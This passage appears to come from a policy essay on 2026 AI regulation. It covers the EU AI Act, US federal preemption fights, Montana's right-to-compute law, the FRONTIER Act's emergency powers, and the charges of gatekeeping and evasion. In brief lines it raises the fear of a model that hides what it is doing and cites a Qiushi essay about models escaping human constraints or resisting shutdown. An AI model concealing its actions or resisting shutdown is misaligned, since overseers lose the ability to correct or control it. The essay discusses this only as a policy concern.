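The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how they trained a model, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their model is classed as a systemic risk.

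Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are much heavier than those of either American state. A company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which routinely apply the proportionality test. The act does not restrict what people do privately with a model, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption protects free inquiry, but the incidents of 2026 arose at that stage.

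### Washington against the states

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times but has never done it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to threaten to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In a March 2026 framework, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

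An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but other pressure has stopped or weakened state AI legislation. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with added protection for children. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

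The case for a single national rule has some merit. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the industry's count of 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, complained at a December panel that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He said such conflicts burden small firms most. That objection is fair for many state laws but weak against SB 53 and RAISE, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

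Fiefia told the same panel that the states are "laboratories of democracy", a phrase Popper would have liked. If California allows 15 days for reporting and New York allows three, people can compare the results and Congress can copy the better rule. A freeze on state laws would end the comparison before it produced anything. Fiefia objected even to a three-year freeze, saying three years is "a lifetime in AI".

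In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) assessed an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act. He thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful overall. The override might pass the proportionality test if Congress first enacted duties at least as strong as those the override removed. Overriding state laws without replacing them fails the test, because a national minimum would give companies much of the uniformity they want and leave people better protected.

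### The right to compute

Montana, by contrast, enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. Under the law, any state restriction on people's ability to own or use computers for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, which is close to a proportionality test. It also requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with AI to have a risk management policy. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, offers other states a model text.

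Montana's law restricts the government and protects private use more directly than any of the others. It would not block a law like SB 53, because reporting on a training run does not prevent the run, but Montana could hardly confiscate home computers without very strong evidence that this was necessary. However, a later legislature can repeal the law. The most sweeping limits on computing would come from Congress or a treaty like the one MIRI drafted, and a state law can't override either. The owner of a large data centre might also be able to invoke Montana's law, though the case for leaving data centres alone is much weaker than the case for leaving laptops alone.

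### What happened after the alarm

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match Anthropic's commitments. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI products then sued the leading companies, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. Competitors who agree to hold back a better product are doing what antitrust law exists to prevent, however good their reasons. A public rule that applied to all of them would avoid this problem, and voters could change it.

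OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and three days later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Trump, who had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", met tech leaders at the White House on 29 September and signed an accord with them that commits their companies to internal controls and external auditors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was at least better than companies grading their own.

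Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on the risks within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Abroad, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to register AI auditors and certify independent ones. Companies don't have to hire them, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Newsom then issued an order that raises the possibility of placing auditors inside the companies and having the state verify a "kill switch".

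Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. All this happened within two months of a warning going viral, and Pinker's account of an open society predicts this kind of response. By early December, however, it had not led to any new federal law. The two changes that most affected the companies' work, the pause and the withheld model, were OpenAI's own decisions, which it can reverse without anyone's approval.

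### Proposals for a regulator

The administration itself had considered a regulator before the alarm. In May, officials discussed clearing some models before release as the government does with medicines. In July, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the model under discussion was FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The proposals before Congress differ mostly in who could stop a model, and when:

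| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Only its developer | The developer's own judgement |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce secretary, with court review | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Department of AI | No deployment of advanced systems without approval, and no superintelligence at all |

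The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would pause the most advanced work until the new department had written its rules, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Some current models already beat nearly everyone at mathematics, so a court would have to decide how many abilities a system must surpass humans in to qualify. A criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids fails the proportionality test, even if its aim is good.

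The FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has the most carefully limited emergency power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. An independent auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary may suspend work on the model, or its use, under a provisional order that expires after 45 days.
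3. A final order needs written findings and expires after 90 days, and the secretary may renew it only on fresh findings.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. Congress receives every order.

No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. That clause answers the complaint that the administration already runs a secret regulatory regime, because a company would know which power the government was using and where to contest it. The expiry dates answer Shklar's worry that officials will keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

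The bill's substantive standard is looser. Auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 1,000 people. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 × $10 million = $1 billion, and a model worth $2 billion to the public would pass. Few people would accept a power station with the same risk. The word "imminent" is also a problem for anyone who shares Wiener's fear, because a machine that hides what it is doing may give no sign of danger until it is too late to issue an order.

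The bill as introduced would have overridden the parts of SB 53 and RAISE that it replaced. In November Trahan published an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to them.

### The charge of gatekeeping

Some opponents think warnings of doom are a bid for power. A September 2026 article in the Dossier, an American newsletter, divides "AI Doomers" into two groups: ideologues around San Francisco, and companies such as Anthropic. It grants that most are sincere, but argues that both groups want "a public-private class of permanent gatekeepers" who would shut out open-source developers and small firms. It compares this to the Covid pandemic, when, in its view, "safety" became a cover for censorship.

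Adam Thierer, a policy scholar who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He took the idea from Wildavsky, and agrees with him that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to dealing with it. A ban on open-weight models in one country, for example, might leave its citizens relying on foreign models that nobody there had tested.

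Some evidence supports the charge. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, when his own company was in the lead. MIRI's proposed treaty would require permission for most frontier research. According to Business Today's *Trump to sit down with tech CEOs on AI* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint safety body called SAFA, which could end up setting rules for rivals outside it.

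The charge applies much less well to the laws in force. A company must spend a great deal to get near their threshold. An H100 chip running at half speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, or about $55 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Smaller developers have no duties under these laws. The threshold could cover small firms as computing gets cheaper, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise it.

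According to the Dossier article, the two camps agree completely in opposing open-source developers and small firms but disagree about how strict the law should be with the largest companies. In October, *Politico* obtained a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden SB 53 and that safety campaigners attacked it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic said it would revise the parts about state law and reconsider the risk thresholds.

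Thierer's argument for a "learning period," in which the states would hold off regulating AI, also has a problem. Legislators learn by trial and error too, and a moratorium stops them from trying laws because some might turn out badly. Wildavsky objected to the same reasoning in regulators.

### The charge of evasion

The opposite accusation is that companies talk about freedom to avoid accountability. Newsom vetoed a stronger predecessor of SB 53 in 2024 after the industry objected. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and others opposed even the weaker version of Scott Wiener's bill.

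The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Leading the Future, a committee that Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also back, planned to spend millions against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. The trade group's claim that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 rests mostly on its own assumption that AI would spread faster and raise tax revenue.

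These records show what companies wanted, but much less about why. An executive may sincerely think a law is bad and also profit from its defeat. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Accusations against either side depend on disclosure, which is also most of what the disputed laws require.

The strongest evidence for the second charge is how companies have behaved. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. A company that does this and also opposes independent audits is asking for trust it has not earned. The White House accord, which the companies preferred to legislation, is itself a form of gatekeeping, because the largest firms decide together what counts as safe and small competitors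 and voters have no say.

### Pinker's signature

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The Next Web* reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The signatories included safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, and Steven Pinker.

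He signed without changing his view of extinction risk, and his long reply to Alexander, published five days later, was as scornful about it as ever. He had already remarked in September on the irony that people who warned about AI were driving the race, and had accused the companies of recklessness. The statement contains nearly the same complaint about one of those companies, and a person can agree with the statement while thinking that superintelligence will never threaten anyone.

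Citizens who disagree about nearly everything else signed a public criticism of a powerful company, and the company was free to answer it. This is evidence against the idea that alarm about AI is inherently illiberal, at least when the alarm concerns what such a company is doing. It gives less support to those who fear extinction, because it shows that people can demand accountability without sharing that fear.

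### A warning in *Qiushi*

The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an explosion of machine intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

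The fear is evidently not inherently liberal either, since a party that censors its critics can hold it and may find it useful. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a rule there to keep AI "under control" could apply both to a system that resists being shut down and to a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen Square. An American reader might also suspect the essay is meant to slow China's rivals.

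But this doesn't make the fear illiberal. Soviet and American scientists both reasonably feared nuclear war. If the party means what its journal printed, the essay weakens one of the most common arguments against restraint, that China would race ahead regardless, and makes an agreement with inspections easier to imagine. The two countries differ in how freely people can respond to the warning. An American who thinks the government is the wrong body to control AI can say so in print and campaign for a different law, but someone in China who thought the same of the party could not publish that reply in *Qiushi*.

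### Dean Ball

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, worries about both the technology and the state. His 2026 essay *2023* calls technology's effect on human life overwhelmingly good. He expects AI to be at least as important as most earlier inventions, and therefore disruptive. He disagrees with "the doomers" that a single system could change the world too suddenly for people to influence the result. He accuses them of defining superintelligence as able to do anything, and so winning any argument about what it could do.

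Ball also writes that he has drawn "a firm line in the sand" against some of the government's actions toward the AI industry, which he says confirmed fears he had held since 2023. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Ball publicly condemned the decision. The administration later put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them around the end of June. These actions showed that a government that had promised never to stifle AI could severely punish one company without any new law.

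Ball's position shows that a person can fear both AI and the government. He approved of SB 53's restraint, and in 2025 he proposed that the government license private bodies to set safety standards, with some protection from lawsuits for developers who chose to meet them. California's certified auditors are a version of this. The arrangement keeps officials from overseeing the models directly, which gives a president with a grudge less power to misuse.

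The weak point of Ball's scheme is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The state can address this by withdrawing the licences of auditors who are too lenient, but it could use the same power against an auditor that refuses to fail a company the president dislikes. The scheme therefore still needs courts that can overrule the licensing body and a requirement that the body publish its reasons.
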